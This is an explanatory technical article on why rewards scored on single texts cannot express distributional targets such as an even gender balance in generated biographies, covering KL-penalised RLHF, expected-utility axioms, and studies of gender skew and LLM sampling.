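# Distributional constraints on language model outputs, and why rewards on single texts cannot express them

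## Rewards for single texts and targets for many texts

A distributional constraint on a language model is a requirement on how often some property occurs across the model's outputs, for instance that half of the biographies it writes be about women. Most requirements that developers place on language models, such as "no slurs" or "answer in French", apply to every output separately, so a reader can check them on a single text. Checking a distributional constraint takes many texts, which causes trouble in training because the usual methods of adjusting a language model's behaviour work from scores on single texts. Researchers have worked on this mismatch since about 2020, often with the balance of women and men as their test case.

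### A language model as a distribution over texts

Given the beginning of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The product of these probabilities over all the tokens in a text is the probability of the whole text. A language model is therefore a probability distribution over texts, in which each possible text x has a probability π(x) and these probabilities sum to one. To sample a text, the software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the text ends, so the same prompt can yield different texts.

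Suppose a model receives the prompt "Write a short biography" many times. The sum of π(x) over every possible biography of a woman is the chance that the next biography will be about a woman. If that chance is 0.07, roughly what Elsahar, Dymetman and Khalifa (2021) measured for a version of GPT-2, about seven in a hundred biographies will be about women in the long run.

Each of those hundred draws is a separate event. In its developer documentation OpenAI describes every text generation request as "independent and stateless", unless the developer sends the earlier messages along with the new one. Nine biographies of men in a row do not make a woman any likelier on the tenth request, just as nine heads do not make tails likelier. A human author filling a book with short lives would probably notice the run of men and correct for it. Separate requests leave no record to correct from, so whatever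 balance the outputs have must already be there in the probabilities. (A single request for ten biographies is another matter, since the later ones then continue a text that contains the earlier ones.)

### How post-training uses scores

Developers first train a language model to predict a very large body of text, then change its probabilities in a stage called post-training. One of the main techniques is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic method in three steps.

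Developers first train the model on examples of good answers until it can follow instructions. The model then produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, typically a copy of the language model altered to return a score for a complete text. The common fitting rule is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers text A to text B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A leads by one point. Although the reward model is fitted to comparisons between two texts, it scores each text separately. This score is called a sequence-level reward, and it does not depend on what else the model produces.

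The last step is reinforcement learning. The model being trained is now called the policy, and each output sampled from it is a rollout. The reward model scores the rollouts, and the training algorithm raises the probability of texts that score well and lowers the probability of those that score badly. It tries to maximise the expected reward, E[r(x)], which is the reward of each possible text multiplied by the policy's probability of producing it, summed over all texts. This is the average score over a long run of outputs. Developers also use rewards that come from a program instead of a reward model, such as a check that the answer to a mathematics problem is right, which also applies to one answer at a time.

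Maximising the reward alone tends to go wrong, because the reward model only approximates what people want and training can find texts that score high but read badly. The usual remedy is to penalise the policy's KL divergence from the base model, which is the language model as it was before this training. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the standard way of applying the penalty. For each sampled text, the algorithm divides the policy's probability of that text by the base model's, takes the logarithm, multiplies it by a constant β, and subtracts the result from the reward model's score.

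If the policy is ten times as likely as the base model to produce a text, the logarithm of that ratio is about 2.3, so the text loses 2.3β points. A text that has become less likely gains a little. The average of this logarithm over everything the policy produces is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The larger β is, the less the policy moves away from the base model to gain reward.

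Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of outputs in which one is preferred to the other, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the base model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of rollouts for each prompt and compares each rollout's reward with the group's average. It makes rollouts with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. In the ordinary version of GRPO, each reward still depends on a single text.

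### Pointwise and distributional constraints

An attribute is a property of a text that a rule or classifier can detect, such as having a woman as its subject. Each attribute has a function φ(x) that equals 1 when text x has the attribute and 0 otherwise. The expectation E[φ(x)] over the policy's outputs is then the share of outputs that have the attribute.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, used this notation to write two quite different kinds of requirement in one form:

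E[φ(x)] = target

For the biography generator, "each text is about a scientist" becomes E[φ(x)] = 1, where φ(x) is 1 if the text is a biography of a scientist and 0 otherwise. Since φ(x) is never more than 1, its average can be 1 only if every text is about a scientist. Khalifa and colleagues call this a pointwise constraint because it applies to each output. "Half the texts are about women" becomes E[φ(x)] = 0.5, where φ(x) is now 1 for biographies of women and 0 otherwise. This is a distributional constraint, which sets the proportion of texts about women without determining whether any particular text is about a woman.

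A biography of Michael Faraday meets a requirement to write about scientists, and a biography of a footballer breaks it, whatever else the generator writes. But a single biography can't show whether a generator meets a requirement to write about women half the time. A generator that meets this requirement and one that never writes about women can both produce the same biography of Faraday, word for word. A sequence-level reward depends only on the text, so it must give that biography the same score in both cases. The same is true of a biography of Marie Curie, which could come from the first generator or from one that writes only about women.

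Looking at more texts helps only gradually, because the constraint applies to the policy's probabilities and any finite batch is a random sample from them. A generator that produces a woman or a man with probability exactly 0.5 each will produce five of each in only about a quarter of batches of ten.

If a reward gives one point to every biography of a woman and none to the rest, the average reward is highest when all the biographies are about women. Elsahar and colleagues object that imposing an attribute on every output only introduces another bias. Khalifa and colleagues go further and call techniques that maximise rewards on individual outputs "incapable of enforcing" distributional conditions. That is too strong when training includes a KL penalty, which depends on the policy's probabilities as well as on the text and can keep the policy producing a mixture.

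An overall share can also be misleading. If a generator writes about nurses and engineers equally often, and makes every nurse a woman and every engineer a man, half the people it describes will be women. Anyone who objects to that result needs a conditional constraint, which is a distributional constraint that must hold separately for each prompt or context, here for each profession.

### Why the mix matters

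Thirty pupils each ask a language model for a short biography of a scientist, and each receives an accurate, well-written biography of a man. No pupil has reason to complain. But all thirty biographies are of men, and nobody will notice unless the pupils compare them.

*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes instance harms from distributional harms. A slur is an instance harm because a single output is enough to cause it. The sentence "He was a doctor" is harmless by itself, but a model may cause distributional harm if it makes doctors male more often than any other gender when nothing in the context calls for it. The paper explicitly connects this distinction to pointwise and distributional constraints. It classifies only four of seventeen existing tests of harmful language as tests for instance harms. Most of these tests therefore already looked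 at aggregates, while training still scored texts one at a time.

DeepMind trained its dialogue system Sparrow with rules that raters could check on a single conversation, including a ban on stereotypes. Its developers point out in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) that a system can obey that rule perfectly, never claiming that women make poor scientists, and still rarely mention a woman when someone asks about notable scientists. They did not measure that imbalance, but they ran a related test of how a model resolves pronouns, scored from 0 for an even balance to 1 if every answer reinforces a stereotype. Reinforcement learning slightly worsened the score, from 0.06 to 0.10.

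A skewed supply of individually harmless depictions may change what people believe, and the best recent evidence on this comes from images. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had 459 Americans search Google for pictures. One group searched for occupations, uploaded a picture for each, and estimated the average age of people in that occupation. Participants who had uploaded a picture of a woman guessed 5.46 years lower than those who had uploaded a picture of a man, and 1.75 years lower than a control group that had searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. The participants picked their own pictures, so part of the 5.46-year gap may reflect what they already thought, and the experiment did not test text from language models. Still, it suggests that people draw conclusions about a whole profession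 from a single picture, which is how a skewed supply would skew their beliefs.

The same researchers had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés under women's and men's names. On average, the women in them were 1.6 years younger than the men and had almost a year less experience. A reader couldn't detect this difference from a single résumé, such as one for a 34-year-old woman.

In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1.5 million profiles of imaginary American workers, each with a short biography, from four models across 41 occupations. They made each request in a separate context, so their setup is close to the biography generator above. In the median occupation, the more common gender accounted for 100% of profiles from DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, 99% from GPT-4 and 89% from Gemini 2.5. These results rest on a single wording of the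 prompt, and other wordings might give different shares.

The models did not always favour the stereotypical gender. Women make up 23% of chefs in US labour statistics, but between 59% and 100% of the chefs in each of the four models' outputs. One female chef is no cause for concern and may even be welcome, but a model that produces almost no male chefs still gives a uniform picture of the profession, as the stereotype does.

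The direction of the skew also varies with the kind of text. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models of the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 generation to begin a story about a character in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation, with a fresh session each time. Depending on the model, the character was a woman in about 65% to more than 80% of the stories. The much older GPT-2 XL made 82% of its characters men. Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the reversal. This is plausible, but GPT-2 XL differs from the newer models in too many other ways for the comparison to show it.

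*Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) reports a gap of only about 2% between women and men across 25 occupations, even without its mitigation method. With the method, Claude produced exactly twelve stories about women and twelve about men for 21 of the 25 occupations. Independent draws from an even distribution would produce that split only about one time in six for any given occupation, so the results probably came from something other than independent sampling, perhaps an explicit instruction or a shared conversation.

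The results for talking animals are very different from those for human professionals. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models, all from 2025 or earlier, continue a story about a bear, a cat or another animal of unstated gender. The animal was male in 40.6% of the 23,800 stories and female in 2.2%. The rest used "it" or a similar neutral pronoun, or just repeated the animal's name. GPT-5.1, the newer of the two OpenAI models in the study, made the animal male in 65.2% of its stories. Avoiding gender works as a remedy for a single text, because a story that calls the bear "it" assumes nothing about the bear's gender. But it does little for the balance among the stories that do assign a gender, where about one animal in twenty was female. When readers of a data-journalism site completed nearly the same story in an earlier survey, 13.4% wrote about a female animal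 and 39.9% about a male one.

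## Why a fixed reward cannot ask for a half-and-half mix, and when it can

To train a biography generator to write about women half the time, a developer using ordinary reinforcement learning would want a reward whose average is highest at exactly that proportion. No reward that scores biographies one at a time has this property. Adding a KL penalty changes which policy is best, so a well-chosen reward can then produce an even balance.

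### Expected reward is a straight line

Let q be the share of a generator's biographies that are about women, so that 1 − q is the share about men. Suppose every biography of a woman earns a points and every biography of a man earns b points. The expected reward is then

q·a + (1 − q)·b = b + q·(a − b)

Plotted against q, this is a straight line with slope a − b, so no choice of a and b puts a peak in the middle. If women's biographies get a higher reward, the line rises until q = 1, and training continues past an even balance. If men's biographies get a higher reward, the line falls, and the best share of women is zero. If both get the same reward, the line is flat, and an even balance scores exactly as well as writing only about men.

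Finer scoring doesn't help, because however a developer scores the possible texts, the expected reward is an average of their scores, weighted by the policy's probabilities. That average can't exceed the highest score, and it equals the highest score only if the policy puts all its probability on top-scoring texts. If one biography of Marie Curie scores higher than every other text, the best policy always writes that biography. If it ties for the highest score with one biography of Michael Faraday, a policy that writes each half the time is optimal, but so is a policy that writes only the Faraday biography. So any fixed reward that makes a balanced policy optimal also makes some completely one-sided policies optimal.

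Splitting the reward over tokens or sentences does not help either, because the points still add up to one total for the text. A reward that is the same for every text provides no training signal. In GRPO, for example, a group of rollouts with equal scores produces no update, because each score equals the group's average.

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general version for agents that move through a series of states and choose an action in each. It describes a policy by how often the agent takes each action in each state. Expected reward is linear in these frequencies, and for any reward that stays fixed over time, at least one of the best policies is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. Some goals have no deterministic solution, so no fixed reward has the same set of best policies as they do.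 The paper's example is spreading visits across states as evenly as possible, which *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) had already treated as a search for the best distribution. An even balance of biographies is another such goal, because a deterministic generator would answer the same prompt with the same biography every time.

Deterministic behaviour is easy to reward. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that if the goal is to follow one particular rule for what to do in each state, a reward of +1 for following it and −1 for departing from it always works. The difficulty arises only when the goal requires a mixture.

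### Preferring a mixture to both of its parts

Economists have argued about such goals for decades, because the standard theory of rational choice under risk rules them out. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences among gambles obey four axioms, each outcome can be assigned a number, its utility, such that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. Expected reward has the same mathematical form, with texts as the outcomes and the policy as the gamble.

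Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain the four axioms. Completeness requires that, for every pair of gambles, either one is preferred or the two are equally good. Transitivity rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The remaining axiom, independence, matters most here. Suppose someone who prefers an apple to a banana is offered two coins with the same chance of landing heads. On heads, the first coin gives an apple and the second gives a banana. On tails, both give chocolate. Independence requires the person to prefer the first coin, however the coins are weighted. In general, mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, must not change which of them is better.

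Let W be a generator that writes only about women and M one that writes only about men. Let H be the balanced generator that tosses a fair coin at each request to decide which of them answers. Suppose a developer likes W at least as much as M. Independence then requires the developer to like an equal mix of W with W, which is just W, at least as much as an equal mix of M with W, which is H. By the same argument, a developer who likes M at least as much as W must like M at least as much as H. A developer who strictly prefers H to both W and M therefore violates independence, so no scores for single biographies can represent that preference.

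Bowling and colleagues examine the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. They prove that the hypothesis, as they formalise it, holds exactly when preferences obey the four axioms and a fifth about how value carries over time. In one of their problem cases, an agent must maximise one expected reward while keeping the expected value of a second at zero or above. Its preference between two options can reverse when both are mixed with the same third option.

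A strict requirement of half women gives an even simpler reversal. A developer with this requirement prefers H to M, since M never writes about women. Mixing each equally with W turns H into a generator that writes about women 75% of the time and M into a balanced one, so the developer now prefers the mixture that contains M.

The strict requirement also violates continuity. Suppose one balanced generator writes well and another writes badly, and the developer still prefers the bad one to M. Under continuity, some mixture of the good one and M would be exactly as good as the bad one. But adding any amount of M lowers the share of women below half, so every such mixture breaks the requirement and ranks below the bad one.

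Wanting a mixture may still be rational. The best-known defence comes from Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on John Harsanyi's derivation of utilitarianism from the assumption that society's preferences should obey the axioms of expected utility. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate Diamond's objection with a single donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Giving it to either patient would be equally good, yet many people think it better to hold a lottery than just to pick one, because a lottery gives the loser what Diamond called a "fair shake".

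Expected utility theory can't rank the lottery above an outright gift, because no result of the draw is better than an outright gift. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows that even very weak requirements of fairness in people's chances conflict with the independence axiom.

The philosopher John Broome replied that the outcomes need a fuller description. A patient who gets the kidney through a fair procedure is in a different situation from one who gets it without one, and once the descriptions include this, a planner can prefer the lottery without violating any axiom. Bradley and Stefánsson partly agree but point out that this leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether that is possible without contradiction. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, defends judging risky policies by their final outcomes, while looking for ways to account for fairness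 in people's chances.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, suggest instead that a 50% chance of getting a good may be worth more than half as much as the good itself. For instance, if that chance is worth 0.6 of a kidney to each of two patients, a lottery between them is worth 1.2 kidneys in total, while giving the kidney to one of them outright is worth 1. They also argue that people whose preferences come from valuing chances in this way need not abandon their plans once part of the uncertainty is gone, as critics of such preferences claim they must.

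Broome's reply also applies to text generation. Under the fuller description, a biography of Faraday from a balanced generator is a different outcome from one produced by a generator that writes only about men, so a developer can prefer the first without violating independence. But the two texts may be identical, so a reward that distinguishes them must depend on the policy as well as the text.

The developer's preference for a mix is also easier to defend than that of Diamond's planner. The planner has only one kidney, so a lottery changes the patients' chances but not how many of them receive it. A generator writes thousands of biographies, so the balance among them affects what readers get. Preferring a balanced mix conflicts with independence if we treat each text as a separate outcome. Someone who treats the whole collection as the outcome can prefer a balanced one and still obey all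 four axioms, which is the idea behind rewards on sets of outputs.

### How a KL penalty makes a mixture optimal

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, write that distributional constraints "cannot be defined" in reward maximisation, where the reward applies to a single sequence. The claim is true when training only maximises reward, at least for constraints that require a mixture. A theorem in the same paper shows why the claim is false once training includes a KL penalty.

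The theorem concerns a policy that maximises expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from the base model. If the policy can be any distribution over texts, the best one multiplies the base model's probability for each text x by e^(r(x)/β), where r(x) is the reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. When the reward is a weighted sum of attributes, the result is an exponential tilt of the base model. A higher reward makes a text more likely, but any text the base model could produce keeps a nonzero probability if its reward is finite.

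For the two kinds of biography, let q₀ be the base model's share of women and let g be the reward gap, the number of extra points that a woman's biography earns. The quantity to maximise is

g·q − β·[q·ln(q/q₀) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

The square bracket is the KL divergence, provided that the policy changes only the balance between women and men and keeps the base model's proportions within each group. The best policy does keep them, since changing them would add to the penalty without earning any reward. The bracket is zero when q equals q₀ and curves upwards on either side, becoming very steep near 0 and 1. Subtracting this curve from the straight line g·q leaves a curve with a single peak somewhere between the two ends. Setting its slope to zero gives the position of the peak:

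q/(1 − q) = q₀/(1 − q₀) × e^(g/β)

The left side is the odds that a biography is about a woman, meaning the number of biographies of women for each biography of a man. These odds equal the base model's odds times a factor that depends only on the reward gap g and β. The exponent g/β is the multiplier, which is the weight on the attribute in the tilt.

Suppose 7.4% of the base model's biographies are about women, close to the share for GPT-2 mentioned earlier. That is one biography of a woman for roughly every 12.5 of men. To balance them, the reward must multiply the odds of a biography being about a woman by 12.5, so with β at 1 the reward gap must be ln 12.5, or about 2.53. A sequence-level reward of 2.53 for each biography of a woman and 0 for each biography of a man has its penalised optimum at 50%.

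The penalty changes each biography's net reward as the policy moves. At the start, the policy equals the base model and there is no penalty, so a woman's biography has a net reward of 2.53 points and a man's has 0. Training then raises the share of women's biographies. When it reaches 50%, each woman's biography is 6.8 times as likely as under the base model and loses 1.91 points to the penalty, which leaves 0.62. Each man's biography is about half as likely as under the base model and gains 0.62. The net rewards are now equal, so training stops changing the balance. If the share of women's biographies overshot to 80%, a woman's biography would have a net reward of 0.15 and a man's 1.53, and training would bring the share back down.

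Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) build a training method on this fact in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*. Of all the distributions that meet a distributional constraint, the one closest to the base model in KL divergence is an exponential tilt, if the target isn't at the very edge of what is attainable. This also holds for constraints on many attributes at once. Their method, CGM-reward, samples texts from the base model, calculates the multiplier from them, and then runs ordinary KL-penalised training with the result as a reward.

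With one attribute, this calculation is mostly counting. Suppose the true share of biographies about women is 7.4%. If 7 of 100 sampled biographies are about women, the estimated factor is 93/7, or about 13.3, and training to the optimum would give 51% women. But a sample of 100 could easily contain 4 or 10 biographies of women by chance, and the final share would then be 66% or 42%, respectively. A larger sample reduces this error. If the sample contains no women, the calculation has no finite answer.

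Smith and colleagues also say that fine-tuning on preferences about individual samples does not address constraints of this kind. Their own method does reward individual samples, but they calculate the size of the reward from the base model.

### What the number depends on

The right figure changes with the base model and the penalty even when the developer's goal stays the same, so 2.53 does not measure how much the developer values biographies of women. The table applies the formula above to several cases.

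| Women in the base model | β | Women after training with a reward gap of 2.53 | Reward gap needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4% | 1 | 50% | 2.53 |
| 18% | 1 | 73% | 1.52 |
| 60% | 1 | 95% | −0.41 |
| 7.4% | 0.5 | 93% | 1.26 |
| 7.4% | 2 | 22% | 5.05 |

With the 60% base model, even the sign of the reward is wrong, because the developer would have to take points away from biographies of women to reach a half-and-half mix. Halving β squares the factor of 12.5. Applying the factor once brings the odds to one to one, and applying it twice brings them to 12.5 women for every man, the reverse of the original imbalance.

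A team may make such changes in ordinary development, replacing the base model with a newer one or lowering β because the policy is learning too slowly, without considering the balance of women and men. One base model can also have very different shares for different prompts, say 18% women among engineers and 60% among nurses, and a single reward gap would then produce two different imbalances. Korbak and colleagues make the related complaint that the developer doesn't openly choose the tilt's target distribution, which instead emerges from the reward and β, a setting with no clear meaning of its own.

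A further problem is that rewards learned from human comparisons can preserve the base model's imbalance. Suppose raters compare equally good biographies of women and men and have no preference between them. They choose the woman's biography half the time, and under the Bradley–Terry model a 50% preference means a reward gap of zero. The factor e^(0/β) is 1 for any β, so the optimal share of women's biographies stays at the base model's 7.4%.

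Raters would have to choose the woman's biography in 92.6% of the comparisons to produce a gap of 2.53. With β at 0.1, the gap would only need to be 0.25, and 56% would be enough. Neither percentage describes what the raters think of the two biographies, and they would need to know the base model's share and β to choose at the right rate.

A balanced base model may become unbalanced even if the reward has nothing to do with gender. Suppose half of its biographies are about women and half are about men. The women's biographies all score 0 for quality, while half of the men's score 1 and the other half score −1, so the average is 0 for both groups. With β at 1, the tilt multiplies the weight of a text that scores 1 by e¹, or about 2.72, and the weight of a text that scores −1 by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The total weight of the men's biographies grows by a factor of 1.54 while the women's stays the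 same, and the share of women falls to 39%. An exponential tilt adds more weight for a high score than it removes for an equally low one, so a difference in the spread of scores is enough to upset the balance.

### Rewards that change with the policy

The objective can include the target if the reward may depend on q, the policy's current share of women. One way is to minimise the squared distance from an even balance, (q − 0.5)², which is lowest at one half for every base model. The negative slope of this objective at the current share gives the points for single texts, so a woman's biography earns 1 − 2q points more than a man's.

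When the share is 7.4%, the difference is 0.85 points in favour of women. It falls to 0.4 when the share reaches 30% and to zero at 50%. At 70%, it is 0.4 points in favour of men. The same biography of Marie Curie can therefore receive a bonus early in training and a penalty later.

Zahavy and colleagues use the same construction for an agent that imitates an expert. The agent minimises the squared distance between how often it visits each state and how often the expert does, and the reward for a state is the expert's frequency minus the agent's. Reinforcement learning software can maximise this reward like any other, as long as something outside the software keeps updating the reward. They describe this as a game in which one player chooses the policy and another sets the rewards.

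The reward has to be updated as the generator changes. If a developer freezes it at the beginning, when it favours women by 0.85 points, and maximises it without a KL penalty, the generator will write only about women. The recalculated reward then favours men, and maximising it fully produces a generator that writes only about men. One method that Zahavy and colleagues analyse produces a mixture from these swings by basing each new reward on the average of all the policies so far. The first policy writes about women 7.4% of the time and the next three do so 100%, 0% and 100% of the time, but the running averages are 54%, 36% and 52%, and they settle towards a half as the rounds continue. A developer could give readers this averaged mix by choosing one of the stored policies at random for each request. Alternatively, small updates can move a single policy gradually towards the target.

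A developer also can't save the final reward and reuse it for the next model. At the target, every biography earns the same reward. With that reward fixed, every mix of biographies earns the same average, so the reward doesn't favor a half-and-half mix.

Smith and colleagues' second method, CGM-relax, combines a squared distance of this kind with a KL penalty and does not need to estimate the multiplier beforehand. However, the penalty still pulls the share towards that of the base model. From a 7.4% base, minimising (q − 0.5)² plus β times the KL divergence gives 14% women when β is 1, about 39.5% when β is 0.1 and 49% when β is 0.01. An error in β leaves the share short of the target, whereas with a fixed reward the same error could also push the share far above the target. The algorithm has to estimate the current share from a batch of outputs, so the effect of one biography on training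 depends on the others in the batch.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish ordinary rewards from "parametric" ones, which change with the policy's parameters. A reward with a KL penalty is parametric. A fixed score of 2.53 could lead to a mixture because the penalised reward still changed with the policy.

Without a penalty, a fixed reward can at best give an even balance the same expected reward as every other balance. With a penalty and a base model that writes about both women and men, the even balance is optimal when the reward gap equals β·ln((1 − q₀)/q₀). Calculating this gap requires both β and the base model's share. No reward fixed in advance, independently of the policy, the base model and the penalty, expresses the requirement that half of the biographies be about women.

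## Asking for a mix by prompt or by preference pairs

Before calculating a reward gap, a developer might try two simpler methods that seem to state the target directly. One is to write "half of these biographies should be about women" into the prompt. The other is to train with DPO on pairs of biographies in which the preferred one is about a woman half the time. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, and neither produced an even balance. Ordinary training on a balanced set of examples came close.

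### Thirty-nine occupations, a hundred answers each

The experiment covers 25 British and 14 American occupations and four small models from 2024, two Qwen and two Llama, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the main task, which is much simpler than writing a biography, the model answers 100 different wordings of a question such as "What is the gender of the nurse?" In a second task it writes a short story about a day in the life of someone in the occupation. The target is either the real share of women in the occupation, taken from official statistics, or an even split.

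Jiang and colleagues measure the mean absolute error. For each occupation, they take the absolute difference between each gender's share of the 100 answers and its target share, then average the two differences. If the target is even and 80 answers say "female" and 20 say "male", both differences are 0.3, so the error is 0.3. They then average these errors over occupations. An excess of female nurses can't cancel out an excess of male engineers in this average, so it tests a conditional constraint. A fair coin would score about 0.04 on an even target, because 100 tosses seldom give exactly 50 heads.

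The table averages the errors over the four models and both countries.

| Method | Question, even target | Question, real shares | Story, even target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Target stated in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Prompt to follow real-world statistics | – | 0.27 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

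Stating an even target in the prompt made almost no difference on average. It helped the larger Llama model, whose error on British occupations fell from 0.34 to 0.20, and hurt the larger Qwen model, whose error on American occupations rose from 0.31 to 0.41. When the target was the real share, prompts that mentioned it increased the average error.

The researchers also asked about the mood of people in each occupation, with a target of one third each for positive, negative and neutral. When the prompt stated this target, the larger Qwen model had an error of 0.444 for every occupation. A model that always outputs the same mood would have exactly this error, because one share would be two thirds too high and the other two would each be one third too low.

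Supervised fine-tuning did far better on the even targets. Here the developer writes a set of example answers in the desired proportions and trains the model to predict them. If a share t of the examples say "female" and the model gives that answer probability q, the average training loss is

−t·ln(q) − (1 − t)·ln(1 − q)

This loss is lowest at q = t, so the target share is the share in the data and does not depend on a penalty constant or the base model's own balance. When the target was an even gender split, this plain method did as well as the one Jiang and colleagues propose, with a lower error in four of the eight combinations of model and country. Their method did clearly better when the target was the real share of women.

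### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

A model has no access to its outputs from other requests, so prompting for half women works only if the model gives "female" a probability of one half in every call.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, show that prompting for a mix can fail badly. They asked GPT-4o to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and it chose A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. When they told it to pick the first or the last of five options with equal probability, it correctly avoided the middle three but always picked the first. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls, and when the prompt ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52%.

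Raising the temperature setting, which flattens the model's probabilities before the software draws a token, doesn't solve the problem. On some of these tasks, the odds between GPT-4o's first and second choices were more than a million to one. Turning such odds into 70 to 30 would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface accepts at most 2.

The same model could write down the distribution. When Jang and colleagues asked for the probabilities in a single call, the total variation distance from the target was 0.03. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in two distributions, so it is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no outcomes in common. Eight prompts that asked for one draw per call, including some with step-by-step reasoning, gave distances between 0.43 and 0.52.

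The prompts behind the 0.03 figure had already stated the target, so the model mostly had to repeat it. A harder test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys, with the real answers as the target. GPT-4o's description was off by 0.22, compared with 0.46 when it answered once as each of 100 imaginary respondents. Describing was still better, but the model's estimates of public opinion were far from exact.

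Post-training seems to cause much of the failure. In the OLMo-2 family, which has a public model from every stage of training, the average distance from the target was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues point out that rewards for single answers make it optimal to repeat one best answer, which is the straight-line argument again. But such rewards can't be the whole explanation, because the distance had already grown during supervised fine-tuning, before any rewards or preferences were used. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on computer code, but without training to follow instructions, sampled about as well as its base model. The base models were also unreliable and failed on both five-option targets.

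Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found similar behaviour in much newer models. They told a model to guard four computer servers by inspecting one per request, each with equal probability, and explained why equal probabilities mattered. They repeated the request 1,024 times. An attacker who knows the frequencies and strikes the server inspected least would succeed 75% of the time against a guard that inspects evenly, 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash, and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

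They also looked directly at the probabilities that smaller models gave to the digits 0 to 9 when asked for a random digit. Qwen3-8B gave a single digit 66% probability, while its base model gave each digit between 5% and 14%.

### Supplying the randomness

Gu and colleagues then put a random number between 0 and 1 into the prompt, which removed most of the difficulty. Given 0.639 and a list of seven colours, Qwen3-32B divided the interval into seven equal parts, found that the number fell in the fifth, and answered with the fifth colour, "purple". With this method, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed a statistical test for sampling digits evenly. Converting a given random number into a choice is arithmetic with one right answer, which language models do much better than random sampling.

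Letting a model run code does not guarantee correct sampling. Models wrote correct programs for drawing a random number, but the results repeated, apparently because the environment started each program from the same seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" sequence. When prompted to take the seed from the clock, Gemini 3.0 Pro sampled correctly, but Gemini 2.5 did not always follow the instruction.

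Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, get the randomness from the model itself. They prompt the model to write a random string first and then work out its choice from that string. To choose between a woman and a man, for example, the model could write "k7Q" and add the characters' standard numerical codes (107, 55 and 81) to get 243. An even total would mean a woman and an odd total a man, so this biography would be about a man. For a target of 30% women, the model could write about a woman only if the total's last digit is 0, 1 or 2.

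This works even if the characters aren't very random. Suppose each character independently has an odd code 70% of the time. The total is then odd 70% of the time with one character, 42% with two, and within a hundredth of a percentage point of 50% with ten. With n characters, the distance from one half is ½ × 0.4ⁿ. Misaki and Akiba prove a bound of this kind for independent characters, and a second one that allows each character to depend on the earlier ones but requires a more elaborate way of combining them.

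They tested the method on five models, with 1,000 calls for each task. On a coin that should land heads 30% of the time, GPT-4o without the method had a Jensen–Shannon divergence (another measure of distance between distributions) of 0.117 from the target, the same as if every answer were "tails". The method reduced this to 0.010. DeepSeek-R1's divergence fell from 0.070 to 0.0015, about as close as a computer's random number generator gets with samples of the same size. The method made results slightly worse only for QwQ-32B on a fair coin, where the baseline was already good.

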